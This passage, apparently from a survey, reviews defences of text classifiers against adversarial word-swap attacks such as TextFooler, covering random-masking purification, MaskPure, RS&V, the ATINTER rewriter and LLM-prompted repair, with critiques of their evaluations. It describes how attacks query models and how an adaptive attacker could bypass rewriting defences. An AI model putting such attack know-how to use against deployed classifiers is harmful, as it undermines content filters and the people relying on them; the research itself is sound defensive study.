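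The extra candidates are also poorer synonyms. Li, Song and Qiu think that long candidate lists seriously damage the meaning of the text, which would give the mask-filler a misleading context. Their settings allowed this because they accepted replacement words with a cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.7 in the original TextFooler. Some of the failures at K = 50 may therefore be texts that people would no longer give the original label, but the paper has no human ratings to show how many.

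The number of candidate replacements per word, K, matters most when the defence is good. On IMDB, raising K from 12 to 50 increased TextFooler's success rate from 78% to 97% against undefended BERT, and from 12% to 45% against the purified system. Testing a defence only at K = 12 can therefore make it look much closer to a solution than it is.

On IMDB at K = 50, purification kept 51.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training. The FreeLB++ figure comes from the 2021 benchmark of Li and colleagues, in which TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words. Undefended BERT kept 10.3% accuracy in that benchmark but only 2.8% in the purification test, so purification seems to have faced the harder attack and its lead may be understated. On AG News, FreeLB++ did better, reaching 51.5% in the benchmark compared with purification's 34.9%. Undefended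 BERT scored nearly the same in both AG News tests, at 19.1% and 19.4% respectively. Li, Song and Qiu leave FreeLB++ out of their AG News comparison.

### MaskPure and the effect of hiding the scores

MaskPure uses two separate BERT networks, an ordinary classifier and a mask-filler tuned on the same dataset, and no adversarial training. Gietz and Kalita tried three ways of combining the predictions for the copies. If five copies receive "positive" probabilities of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16, the system can return the average (0.726), the share of copies classified as positive (0.8), or 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other. All three methods give the same label here, but each reveals less to the attacker than the one before.

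| What the system returns | AG News, K = 12 | AG News, K = 50 | IMDB, K = 12 | IMDB, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's probabilities, no defence | 29.5% | 16.5% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Average probabilities | 63.9% | 53.5% | 73% | – |
| Share of the votes | 76.3% | 69.3% | 75% | – |
| Winning label only | 85.8% | 84.0% | 82% | 64% |

(All figures are accuracy under a live TextFooler attack. The defended IMDB figures rest on 100 reviews.)

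The 30-point difference on AG News at K = 50 comes mostly from withholding the probabilities that TextFooler relies on, rather than from better repair. TextFooler selects words and replacements by how much they lower the correct label's probability. If the system always returns 1 until the label flips, TextFooler cannot tell which words matter or which replacements bring it closer to a flip. A longer list of candidate replacements then hardly helps the attack, which explains why accuracy on AG News barely drops between K = 12 and K = 50 in the last row.

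Li and colleagues had already found this effect in RanMASK, which masks words and leaves the blanks unfilled. RanMASK is a certified method that uses the same kind of randomness to prove robustness, through randomized smoothing. When it masked only 5% of the words and returned averaged predictions, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 21.5%, hardly better than with no defence. When it returned votes instead, accuracy was 68.6%. They therefore recommend averaging when testing a new defence.

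A service could hide its probabilities without masking any words, and some attacks, such as HLA, need only the predicted label. Gietz and Kalita did not test HLA.

Gietz and Kalita report a large lead over Li, Song and Qiu, but they compare MaskPure's label-only scores with the other method's averaged ones. When both scores are averaged, MaskPure is 19 points ahead on AG News at K = 50, two points ahead at K = 12, and eight points behind on IMDB. Its undefended BERT was also more accurate on AG News (95.9% against 92.0%). Gietz and Kalita suggest that training one network for two tasks limits its performance. The AG News result at K = 50 fits that explanation, but the other two comparisons give it little support.

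MaskPure does extend the method to misspellings. Under the character-level attack DeepWordBug, averaging raised accuracy on AG News from 37.1% to 68.9%.

### RS&V: random synonyms instead of masks

Masking removes useful words along with the attacker's. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) masked 40% of the words in 1,000 AG News items that a convolutional network had labelled correctly, leaving the blanks unfilled. The network still labelled over 90% of them correctly. The same masking restored the correct label for about half of the versions that TextFooler had altered. Replacing words with random synonyms restored more correct labels and caused fewer errors on the unattacked items.

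RS&V, the system they built on this result, makes 25 copies of each text. In each copy it replaces 60% of the words (80% in long IMDB reviews) with random synonyms, drawn from WordNet and from the nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. It skips the commonest words. Then it adds up the classifier's scores *f* over the copies and takes the highest:

*y*ᵥ = argmax Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)

RS&V flags the text as adversarial if *y*ᵥ differs from the classifier's label for the unchanged text. Although RS&V was presented as a detector, the flag does not affect the answer, because the system returns *y*ᵥ either way. A false alarm therefore does harm only if the vote is wrong. With RS&V, BERT's accuracy on clean text fell by less than one point on AG News and Yahoo and rose slightly on IMDB.

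The copies can contain strange wording, such as "blue users at risk" instead of "puts users at risk" in a news item about a browser security flaw. The attack had changed the item's predicted class from Science/Technology to World, and the copies' combined vote changed it back with a probability of 93.6%.

In tests on fixed sets of attacked texts, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 9.5%. RS&V raised it to 89.1%, and FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones, raised it to 83.0%. On AG News, accuracy was 92.5% with RS&V and 89.2% with FGWS, but the attack was easy to defend against because it had only reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 61.3%, compared with 12% to 20% in other studies.

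Wang, Xiong and He, who invented RS&V, ran the live attack only on the convolutional network and AG News. FGWS dropped from 77.5% against ready-made TextFooler texts to 50.7% when the attack could query it, presumably because the attack shifted to common words. RS&V dropped only from 86.0% to 85.0%. They attribute the small drop to its randomness, which makes it hard for the attack to find good substitutions.

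The 85% might not hold up against other attacks, because TextFooler was not adapted to the noise and RS&V draws some of its synonyms from the same kind of vectors that TextFooler uses. Sharing synonyms with the attacker helped SAFER, a certified method that also averages over random synonyms. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SAFER kept 46.6% accuracy on AG News when it shared the attacker's synonyms and 31.8% when it did not.

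### The cost, and the risk for short texts

The repair runs on every text, attacked or not. With ten copies, purification takes ten passes through the mask-filler and ten through the classifier, while the undefended system takes one pass in total. MaskPure takes 22 passes and RS&V takes 26. The extra passes also make testing slow. TextFooler averages 357 queries per text on AG News, and an attack on purification with that many queries would need 7,140 passes per text. Li, Song and Qiu cut some of their tests to 100 texts for this reason, as did Gietz and Kalita.

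In a long review, many words point to the same label, but the label of a short sentence may depend on one word. If "excellent" is masked in "The soup was excellent", BERT could fill the gap with "excellent", "cold" or "terrible", which all fit. At a 30% masking rate with 11 copies, there is an 8% chance that most copies lose "excellent". At 90%, nearly all of them would lose it in almost every run.

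On AG News, which has about 40 words per item, heavier masking made RanMASK with BERT more accurate under attack by TextFooler but less accurate on clean text. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that increasing the share of masked words from 30% to 90% raised accuracy under TextFooler from 24.1% to 54.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 90.1%.

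None of the papers that introduced purification, MaskPure and RS&V tested texts much shorter than that. In Yang and Li's later comparison, RS&V did much worse on SST-2's short sentences than on AG News items. It also did badly on Amazon reviews, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

### Later versions

Researchers have since used random masking for other purposes. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) detects attacks by masking and refilling words and checking how the classifier's output changes. *RobustMask* (2025) applies voting over masked copies to models that rank search results, and *CluCERT* (2025) combines masking with replacement by similar words to certify the robustness of large language models.

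In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) reword the whole post instead of masking random words. They argue that random masking treats all words alike, while attackers target the influential ones, and that word-level noise does little against a rephrased sentence. Their system uses LLaMA, an open-weight language model, to write *N* rewordings of a post, then averages the detector's probability that the text is harmful over the rewordings and the original post. The full version also combines several detectors and trains them on attacked texts.

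They derive a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer:

*P*(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(*N* + 1)δ²]

where σ² is the variance of the detector's probability over texts with the same meaning, and δ is the distance between its mean and the decision threshold. With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, ten rewordings guarantee a correct answer at least 79% of the time, and more rewordings raise the figure.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that an attack can break. It assumes that the incoming post is a typical wording, but the attacker chose that wording because the detector scores it low. It also assumes that the detector's errors on different rewordings are uncorrelated. If LLaMA keeps the attacker's misleading phrase in most of the rewordings, the detector will tend to make the same error on them, and generating more will not help.

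## Repair by a trained rewriter: ATINTER

Unlike random masking and random synonyms, ATINTER, built by Gupta and colleagues, learns from recorded attacks how to undo them. It rewrites every incoming text before the victim classifier labels it, so it needs no detector. Against live TextFooler attacks, it protects news items well but short film reviews and sentence pairs much less. Gupta and colleagues expect the rewriter itself to be hard to attack, but they did not test this, and experiments on similar systems mostly suggest otherwise.

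### Learning to restore the original words

The rewriter is a T5, a network from Google that reads one text and generates another, one word piece at a time. To make training data, Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on texts and kept the version after each replacement, including those from before the label flipped. They trained T5 to turn each version back into the original text. They also trained it to reproduce unaltered texts, so that it would learn to leave ordinary text alone.

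If TextFooler attacked the restaurant sentence by changing "excellent" and then "friendly", it would yield three training pairs:

| Input to T5 | Output T5 should produce |
|---|---|
| The soup was excellent and the staff were friendly | The soup was excellent and the staff were friendly |
| The soup was admirable and the staff were friendly | The soup was excellent and the staff were friendly |
| The soup was admirable and the staff were amiable | The soup was excellent and the staff were friendly |

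Call the original *x*, made up of word pieces *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and call the versions *x̂*⁰ (the original again), *x̂*¹, up to *x̂*ᵏ. Training adjusts T5's weights φ to minimise

*L*(φ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log *p*φ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁, *x̂*ⁱ)

added up over all the original texts. The loss is small when T5 gives each original word piece a high probability, given the attacked version and the pieces it should already have written.

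The intermediate versions matter in a live attack because TextFooler checks the classifier's response after every swap. If T5 immediately turns "admirable" back into "excellent", the probability of "positive" hardly changes, so TextFooler treats the swap as ineffective. A rewriter trained only on finished attacks might miss a single swap in an otherwise normal sentence.

The formula also suggests that the method should fail when an attacker's substitute is a common word that fits its sentence. If "admirable" occurs in 100 training inputs and TextFooler put it there in 80 of them, T5 should usually replace it. But if a word is nearly always genuine, copying it gives the lowest loss, even in the rare cases where an attacker chose it. The surrounding words can shift these odds, but they provide little evidence of an attack when the substitute fits.

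### Results under live attack

In the main test, TextFooler could query the rewriter and classifier together without limit. The scores below are 100 minus the attack's success rate, and the last column shows how much ATINTER reduced that rate. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | BERT, no defence | BERT with ATINTER | Cut in the attack's success rate |
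|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 18.2% | 73.0% | 67% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 4.8% | 24.0% | 20% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 1.1% | 16.1% | 15% |

On SST-2, ATINTER beat the best earlier defence Gupta and colleagues tested by more than four points. It also lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, to 92.0%, compared with 2.5 points for the earlier defence. Still, TextFooler succeeded on about three quarters of the sentences it attacked through the rewriter.

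Length probably explains part of the gap between news and reviews. An AG News item has about 40 words, and TextFooler changed 22% of them, or roughly nine, in its original test on BERT. A film-review sentence has about 20 words, and TextFooler changed 16% of them, or about three, in Bhandari and Chen (2023), *Lost In Translation*. Every swap has to survive the rewriter. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, all three would survive 51% of the time and all nine 13% of the time. A real attack can try other positions when one fails, so the true difference is smaller. A longer text also gives T5 more context for guessing the original word.

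Length can't be the whole reason, though. *GenFighter*, which tested another rewriting defence live, cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT by 47% on SST-2, 66% on AG News and 64% on IMDB. IMDB reviews are more than six times as long as AG News items, yet they were no easier to defend. News topics may be easier to protect because an item about a football match usually has several words specific to sport, while the sentiment label of even a fairly long review can depend on one adjective.

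MNLI is harder still. In the pair "The committee postponed the vote" and "The committee delayed the vote", the label depends on how "delayed" relates to "postponed". If an attacker changes "delayed" to "obstructed", the second sentence is still normal English, and T5 could reasonably copy it. The old label may also no longer be right, since obstructing a vote is not the same as delaying it. Some of the 83.9% of attacks that still succeed on MNLI may therefore be changes of meaning that no rewriter should be expected to reverse.

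### Other classifiers, tasks and attacks

The training formula does not include the victim classifier, which influences the rewriter only through the swaps that TextFooler chose when attacking it. One rewriter should therefore be able to protect several classifiers, and Gupta and colleagues found that ATINTER did improve the robustness of classifiers it had not been trained for. A rewriter trained only on SST-2 film reviews also raised the score on AG News by more than ten points, compared with 55 points when ATINTER was trained on news.

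ATINTER transferred less well to BAE. One would expect this from its training formula, since BAE's substitutes fit their sentences and so look more like words that T5 has learned to copy. RAPID's detector also did less well against BAE on news items. But many readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues did not give BAE's texts their original label either, so a low score on BAE is partly due to a problem with the attack.

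A later retest by Jiang and colleagues covers three other attacks and includes a different kind of trained rewriter. They had GPT-4o paraphrase, summarise and back-translate 10,000 sentences from the internet, none of which came from an attack. They then trained three copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to imitate the results. As in their GPT-4o system, a vote over the three rewritings decides the label.

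| Attack | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, ATINTER | SST-2, GPT-2 rewriters | AG News, no defence | AG News, ATINTER | AG News, GPT-2 rewriters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 91.0% | 88.8% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 4.7% | 24.2% | 74.0% | 17.3% | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| PWWS | 12.3% | 24.9% | 76.5% | 41.5% | 63.5% | 86.3% |
| TextBugger | 27.4% | 41.9% | 80.1% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 84.1% |
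| DeepWordBug | 15.5% | 26.4% | 85.9% | 32.9% | 43.7% | 78.3% |

(The victim is BERT on SST-2 and RoBERTa on AG News. One caption in the paper assigns the SST-2 figures to RoBERTa on AG News, but the text and the appendix both contradict it.)

On AG News, ATINTER gained 57 points against TextFooler and only 11 to 22 against the other attacks. It did worst against DeepWordBug's misspellings, which TextFooler never produces. Much of what the rewriter learned therefore seems specific to TextFooler. The obvious remedy is to train on several attacks at once, but nobody appears to have published a version of ATINTER trained that way.

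The GPT-2 rewriters do far better under attack but lose three to six points of clean accuracy. It is unclear how much of that lead is real. Jiang and colleagues describe attacking the classifier first and applying the defences afterwards. This fixed-set test should be much easier than a live one, yet ATINTER's TextFooler scores, 24.2% and 74.4%, are almost the same as the 24.0% and 73.0% that Gupta and colleagues measured live. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 277, so the match could be chance. If ATINTER faced a live attack and the GPT-2 rewriters did not, the comparison is unfair to ATINTER.

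### Size and speed

Increasing the rewriter's size from 60 million to 3 billion parameters raised ATINTER's average score under attack from 21.9% to 45.9%. The gain is not surprising, because restoring a word from context requires general language ability. But the larger rewriter has about 27 times as many parameters as the BERT classifier it protects, and a defender with that much computing power could also consider a larger classifier.

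ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that modifies the classifier's last layer and doesn't generate text. ATINTER is slower because its T5 model has to write out the whole text again, even if it changes nothing. It is still faster than a repair by RAPID, though RAPID repairs only the texts it flags. An attack through the rewriter would also be quick, taking about 34 seconds per text at TextFooler's average of 357 queries on AG News.

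### Does the rewriter need to learn from attacks?

An ordinary paraphraser gave no protection when *GenFighter* tested one, although the GPT-2 results might suggest that any fluent rewording would work. *GenFighter* put a T5 paraphraser in front of RoBERTa and ran TextFooler against the two together. Adding the paraphraser lowered accuracy under attack from 49.6% to 45.4% on AG News and from 33.6% to 31.1% on SST-2. The paraphraser probably preserved many of the attacker's words, and the attack could search for the ones it preserved.

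The complete system reached 79.7% and 60.9%. It makes several paraphrases and scores each by how closely the classifier's internal features resemble those of its training texts. It keeps the most typical paraphrases and paraphrases them again if they still look unusual. The final label comes from a weighted average of the predictions. The classifier has also been trained on paraphrases, so the gain doesn't come from rewriting alone. The scores don't show that this system beats ATINTER, because the attack in this test was evidently weaker. Undefended RoBERTa kept 33.6% on SST-2 here, while undefended BERT kept 4.8% in ATINTER's test.

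General paraphrasing and learned restoration contrast more clearly in work on detecting machine-written text. Shill and Nandi paraphrased each document five times before running a detector. The detector's AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unattacked text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that an attacker had paraphrased. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) instead trained a model to recover the original wording of paraphrased text, much as ATINTER does for word swaps. With a test for whether a text had been paraphrased, this raised the AUROC of seven detectors by an average of 22%, and a model trained on one kind of text also worked on another. These detectors depend on style, which a sentiment classifier can mostly ignore, so restoring the exact wording matters more for the detectors.

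### Can an attacker fool the rewriter?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that ATINTER would be hard to attack because an attacker cannot see the rewriter's output scores and because models that generate text are harder to attack than classifiers. They did not explore the question.

Hiding the rewriter's scores does not help much if the classifier's probabilities are still visible. TextFooler only has to check whether a swap lowers the final probability of the correct label, whichever of the two networks causes the drop. In the live test, it had access to these probabilities and beat the combined system on 76% of the SST-2 sentences it attacked.

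Even hiding all the scores may not be enough to stop attacks. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked systems that retrieve evidence for a claim and then judge it true or false. Their attacker, a language model, received only that verdict and had ten attempts per claim. It succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against three modern systems. But it could rephrase the whole claim, which gave it much more freedom than TextFooler has.

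For the claim about text generators, Gupta and colleagues cite *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), which supports it only in part. *Seq2Sick* concludes that text generators are more robust than image classifiers. However, by changing two or three words on average, its attack made a summarising network produce a summary that differed from the original summary at every position for 84% to 86% of the texts. The attack needed access to the network's internals, and its substitutes were often not synonyms (one changed "asia 's leaders" to "lynn 's leaders"). But an attacker of ATINTER does not need a completely different output, since one wrong adjective may be enough.

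Sarizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, study a setup closer to ATINTER's. They adapted TextFooler to attack an English–French translator followed by a sentiment or topic classifier, using only the outputs of both. Changing "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" to "unflinchingly bleak and upsetting" produced French that means roughly "light and moving, endless". The classifier correctly labelled this positive, so the mistake was the translator's. The attack changed the class of the translation for 40% of SST-2 sentences and 23% of AG News items, as judged by a separate classifier. It succeeded much more often when it could fool either network instead of having to fool the translator, and an attacker of ATINTER also needs to fool only one of the two networks.

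Bhandari and Chen provide the most direct evidence, using translation into another language and back as the rewriting step. Over 66% of the adversarial texts from six ordinary attacks stopped working after translation through at least one of three languages. BAE's texts survived best and TextFooler's worst. Bhandari and Chen then added the translation step to the attacks, which discarded any candidate that no longer fooled BERT after translation. The adapted attacks kept between 60% and 75% of their original success rates, and by design every text they counted as a success survived translation. When translated through a language left out of the search, 67% to 74% of the adapted TextFooler texts still worked, compared with about 51% of ordinary ones.

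Those texts may not be good adversarial texts. On Yelp reviews, the adapted TextFooler changed 56% of the words, up from 41%, and the paper includes no human ratings. Limiting the number of changes would probably make the attack succeed much less often. Still, the experiment shows that a rewriting step can seem effective against ready-made adversarial texts but lose most of its effect once the attacker includes it in the search.

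ATINTER's live results include that kind of search, which makes them more credible than most repair scores. But TextFooler chose its candidates without taking the rewriter into account. An adaptive attacker could train a similar T5, find which substitutes it copies unchanged, and try those first. No such attack on ATINTER seems to have been published, though it would take little compute.

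## Repair by prompting a large language model

ATINTER had to learn from recorded attacks, but a large language model can rewrite text on instruction, so the defender only has to write a prompt. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite attacked AG News items before BERT labelled them. They report 81.3% accuracy at K = 50, compared with 19.4% for undefended BERT.

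The prompt included the correct label, which a real defender does not have. When GPT-3.5 was given only the attacked text and asked to paraphrase it, accuracy was 52.7%. Later papers report better results without the label, but most leave open whether the defender should drop the small classifier and ask the large model for the label instead.

### A prompt that contains the answer

The prompt gives GPT-3.5 the role of a teacher grading a quiz, where the attacked text is the question and BERT's wrong label is the student's answer. It states that an attack has altered the sentence, lists the possible labels and gives the correct one as the "true answer". GPT-3.5 is then instructed to write a new sentence that means the same as the altered one but will be classified under the correct label.

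| BERT's accuracy under TextFooler | No defence | Random masking (Li, Song and Qiu) | GPT-3.5, given the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, K = 12 | 32.8% | 61.5% | 83.6% |
| AG News, K = 50 | 19.4% | 34.9% | 81.3% |
| IMDB, K = 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% | 79.3% |
| IMDB, K = 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% | 73.5% |

A system that already has the correct label could return it and score 100%. The last column measures how often GPT-3.5 can turn an attacked text into one that BERT assigns to a category named in advance. A useful control would be to name a wrong category and count how often BERT assigns the rewritten text to it. If this happened nearly as often, the 81.3% would be evidence of GPT-3.5's ability to write text that fits a requested category rather than of repair. Moraffah and colleagues did not report such a control.

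The comparison with masking is also uneven because the two methods faced different tests. Moraffah and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite a fixed set of texts that TextFooler had already altered, but they copied the other two columns from Li, Song and Qiu, whose masking system faced live attacks. The fixed set may also be why a longer candidate list hardly hurts GPT-3.5 on AG News, since the attacker could not use the extra words against the rewriting step. Even with both advantages, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than masking on IMDB at K = 12.

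The copied 19.4% comes from a different BERT, with a clean accuracy of 92.0% instead of 95.1%. It is probably still close to the right figure, because Gietz and Kalita's more accurate BERT did about as badly under the same attack.

### What happens with less help

Moraffah and colleagues also tried two reduced prompts on AG News, with BERT as the classifier.

| Prompt | What GPT-3.5 receives | Accuracy |
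|---|---|---|
| Full | Attacked text, wrong label, correct label, list of labels | 81.3% |
| Middle | The same, minus an instruction about correcting the label | 78.0% |
| Paraphrase | Attacked text only | 52.7% |

It is unclear whether the middle prompt still contained the correct label. Moraffah and colleagues say they deleted the instruction to generate text that would correct the wrong label, which suggests that the label itself stayed in. But they conclude from the 78% that the method works about as well when the correct label is unknown, which only follows if the label was removed. The team's later patent application, *Systems and Methods for Adversarial Text Purification via Large Language Models* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), doesn't resolve this. It again describes the middle prompt as dropping an instruction, and one of its claims lists the correct label among the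 contents of the prompt.

Even without the correct label, the middle prompt would give GPT-3.5 more information than a defender usually has. It presumably still stated that the text had been attacked and that BERT's label was wrong, which only a perfect detector could supply.

So a defender could expect to reproduce only the 52.7% out of the three figures. It is still an improvement. If this BERT was about as vulnerable as the one that scored 19.4%, the attack flipped its predictions on about 76 of every 100 texts, and paraphrasing restored about 33 of them, a repair rate of 44%. A fairer prompt might do better, such as one warning that the text *may* have been altered.

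### Rewriting without the label

GPT-4o did much better in Jiang and colleagues' system, which votes over a paraphrase, a summary and a back-translation. None of these requires the label. In their fixed-set test on SST-2, the vote raised BERT's accuracy from under 16% on each attack to 79.1% on TextFooler's texts, 82.0% on PWWS's and 89.5% on DeepWordBug's misspellings.

Jiang and colleagues also write that each kind of rewriting, used alone, brought RoBERTa back above 75% on AG News, far better than GPT-3.5's 52.7% with BERT. GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, but the classifier and the prompts also differ. Jiang and colleagues wrote five prompts and kept the best three by trial and error, so their scores may be a little high if they used the test texts to choose the prompts.

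Chai and colleagues separately tested the method of Moraffah and colleagues on tweets about news events that journalists had marked as rumour or not. They compared it with their own method, which averages over LLaMA's rewordings and does not need the label. In the prompt, they warn LLaMA that the text may contain misspellings, swapped synonyms or rephrased sentences, and ask for new versions with the same meaning. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

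| Defence for BERT | DeepWordBug | TF-adj | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Method of Moraffah and colleagues | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA rewordings, averaged | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, and ExplainDrive looks for the words that matter most to the prediction and alters them in several ways. Three of the four attacks succeeded least often against the label-free rewordings. This result is better evidence for prompted rewriting than the original 81.3%, because it does not depend on what the other system's prompt contained.

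Chai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the details of the detector. If their attacks also ran through the rewriting step, they tested the whole defense, and their results are stronger evidence for prompted rewriting than the rest.

They chose LLaMA partly because many advanced models will not respond to harmful text. This could be a serious obstacle for a hate-speech filter, since the rewriter would refuse most often on the posts that the filter exists to catch. (A refusal would at least be a hint about the label.)

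### Large models as both rewriter and classifier

Two systems use a prompted rewriter to protect another large model instead of BERT. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024) describes one of them, LLAMOS. Its prompt contains a description of the classification task, a warning that some inputs may have been attacked, and an instruction to leave ordinary text unchanged. The model is instructed to rewrite attacked text as a sentence that gets the correct label, but the prompt does not specify which label is correct.

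LLAMOS was tested against PromptAttack, which has a language model write the adversarial text. PromptAttack has nine variants, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and short additions such as ":(" or a meaningless handle. Its ensemble version keeps whichever result is most likely to fool the classifier. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, LLAMOS lowered the ensemble's success rate on SST-2 from 56.0% to 23.8%. The average success rate over six tasks fell from 42.3% to 13.2%.

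The same paper's accuracy figures for SST-2, 43.0% without repair and 82.5% with it, seem to be measured differently, which makes the gain look larger. The 82.5% is the average over the nine variants used singly, while the 43.0% matches the accuracy expected under the ensemble. Judging from the success rates, accuracy with repair under the ensemble attack was about 74%. The samples also seem to have been small, because most of the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 128.

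Lin and colleagues then had a second model attack the repaired sentences again, changing at most two letters. Accuracy dropped from 96.1% to 56.3%, and another repair raised it to 84.4%. After five rounds, accuracy was 90.6% after repair and 28.1% after the next attack. If the service always repairs a text last, the accuracy after repair is what matters, and it is good. But the attacker targeted the classifier and could not test wordings on the repair step, so the repeated rounds do not test the whole system against a live attack.

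### ExplainableGuard

Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExplainableGuard*, use DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their prompt takes it through four checks:

- characters, such as look-alike letters and typos
- words, such as odd synonyms and suspicious insertions
- sentence structure, including embedded commands
- meaning in context

It then returns a verdict on whether the text is adversarial, a cleaned text and a short explanation. GPT-3.5 labels the cleaned text.

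Guan and colleagues define the system as a function of the input text alone, so it appears to receive neither the correct label nor the classifier's prediction. Two of the explanations they print mention sentiment analysis, so either the prompt specifies the task or DeepSeek-Reasoner inferred it.

They tested it with PromptAttack on SST-2, a sample of QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and IMDB. They report attack success rates but not accuracy.

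| Dataset | Ensemble attack, undefended | With ExplainableGuard | Attack with added examples, undefended | With ExplainableGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 40.9% | 75.2% | 48.6% |
| RTE | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.1% | 10.3% |
| QQP (sample) | 21.5% | 18.6% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| IMDB | 38.7% | 30.1% | – | – |

The results are modest outside RTE. On SST-2, LLAMOS cut the ensemble attack's success rate to 23.8%, compared with 40.9% for the method of Guan and colleagues, who acknowledge that LLAMOS is the stronger defence on that dataset. Their undefended figures for SST-2 and RTE match those of Lin and colleagues to two decimal places, so they probably come from earlier work rather than a new run.

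The paper's main claim is about the explanations. Two people rated the explanations for 40 successful defences, ten from each dataset, on five-point scales. Explanations with step-by-step reasoning averaged 4.09 for clarity and 3.92 for specificity, compared with 2.99 and 3.02 for explanations from the same prompt without it. The raters found the reasoned explanations less concise (3.23 against 3.62). At least one of the two raters would have trusted the defence on similar inputs for 72.5% of the items (29 of 40), compared with 42.5% without the reasoning.

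That rule counts an item as trusted even when the raters disagree. A bigger limitation is that the study included only successes, so it can't show whether the explanations would help anyone notice a failure. The raters saw the attacked text, the cleaned text and the explanation, but apparently not the original text.

A model can repair a text correctly and still give a clear but wrong explanation. In one question about New Year's resolutions, the attack changed "goal" to "gaol". DeepSeek-Reasoner corrected the spelling but wrongly said that "gaol" is a homophone of "goal"; it is pronounced like "jail". It also corrected "gurl" in a news sentence about a murder plot, but suggested that the misspelling was an attempt to get past child-safety filters, for which the text gives no evidence. The explanations should not be taken as a reliable account of what the attacker did.

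### When the rewrite changes the meaning

A large language model can write a fluent repair that changes the meaning of the original. One AG News item says that US consumer prices fell as a run-up in energy costs reversed. TextFooler's changes included replacing "reversed" with "quashed", and in GPT-3.5's repair, prices fell *because of* a significant increase in energy costs. BERT labelled the repaired text "business" with a probability of 0.999. The error is harmless for a topic label, but it would matter if a service passed the rewritten text on to readers.

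Other rewrites keep the attacker's words. In an item about email fraud, the attack had changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa". GPT-3.5 kept the phrase in its repaired version, but BERT still gave that version the correct science label with a probability of 0.994.

Repair is more delicate in sentiment classification. Lin and colleagues report a failure in which PromptAttack changed "a charming and often affecting journey" to "not a charming and often affecting journey" and added a meaningless handle. LLAMOS removed the handle but kept the "not". The classifier then labeled the sentence negative, which counts as an error because the original was positive, even though negative is the correct label for the sentence it received.

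ExplainableGuard changed "hate" to "love" in an IMDB review that ended "except for that, I hate the movie", and this counted as a successful defence. The context supports the change, since the reviewer had just complained about the ending of a film they otherwise seemed to like. In another case, it correctly deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a sentence of praise, but a sarcastic reviewer could have written the word on purpose.

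The usual scoring rewards a model for changing whatever contradicts the surrounding text. A model that always does this will score well if all the test texts have been attacked. But ordinary reviews are often mixed or ironic, and the same model would replace the writer's opinion with a more consistent one.

### Ordinary texts and running costs

For that reason the results on unattacked text matter, but few of these papers report them. Jiang and colleagues found no loss with GPT-4o. Moraffah and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 95.1% for their system on AG News, but this is BERT's own score before the attack, so it does not show how rewriting affects unattacked news. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues report accuracy on clean text after repair. The omission by Guan and colleagues is odd, because their system, ExplainableGuard, issues a verdict on every text and its false-alarm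 rate would have been easy to measure.

Testing has probably been weak largely because it takes so much time and money. A live TextFooler attack on 1,000 AG News items would need about 357,000 rewrites, or over a million model calls if each text is rewritten three times, as in Jiang and colleagues' method. Guan and colleagues used only a sample of QQP for this reason. They consider their system too slow for real-time services with heavy traffic, and suggest using it for offline analysis or for small numbers of critical texts.

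These prices and delays will have changed. GPT-3.5 was already old when some of these tests took place, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner are now well behind the best models. A current model would presumably write more faithful paraphrases and be better at labelling the text directly.

### What is left for the small classifier

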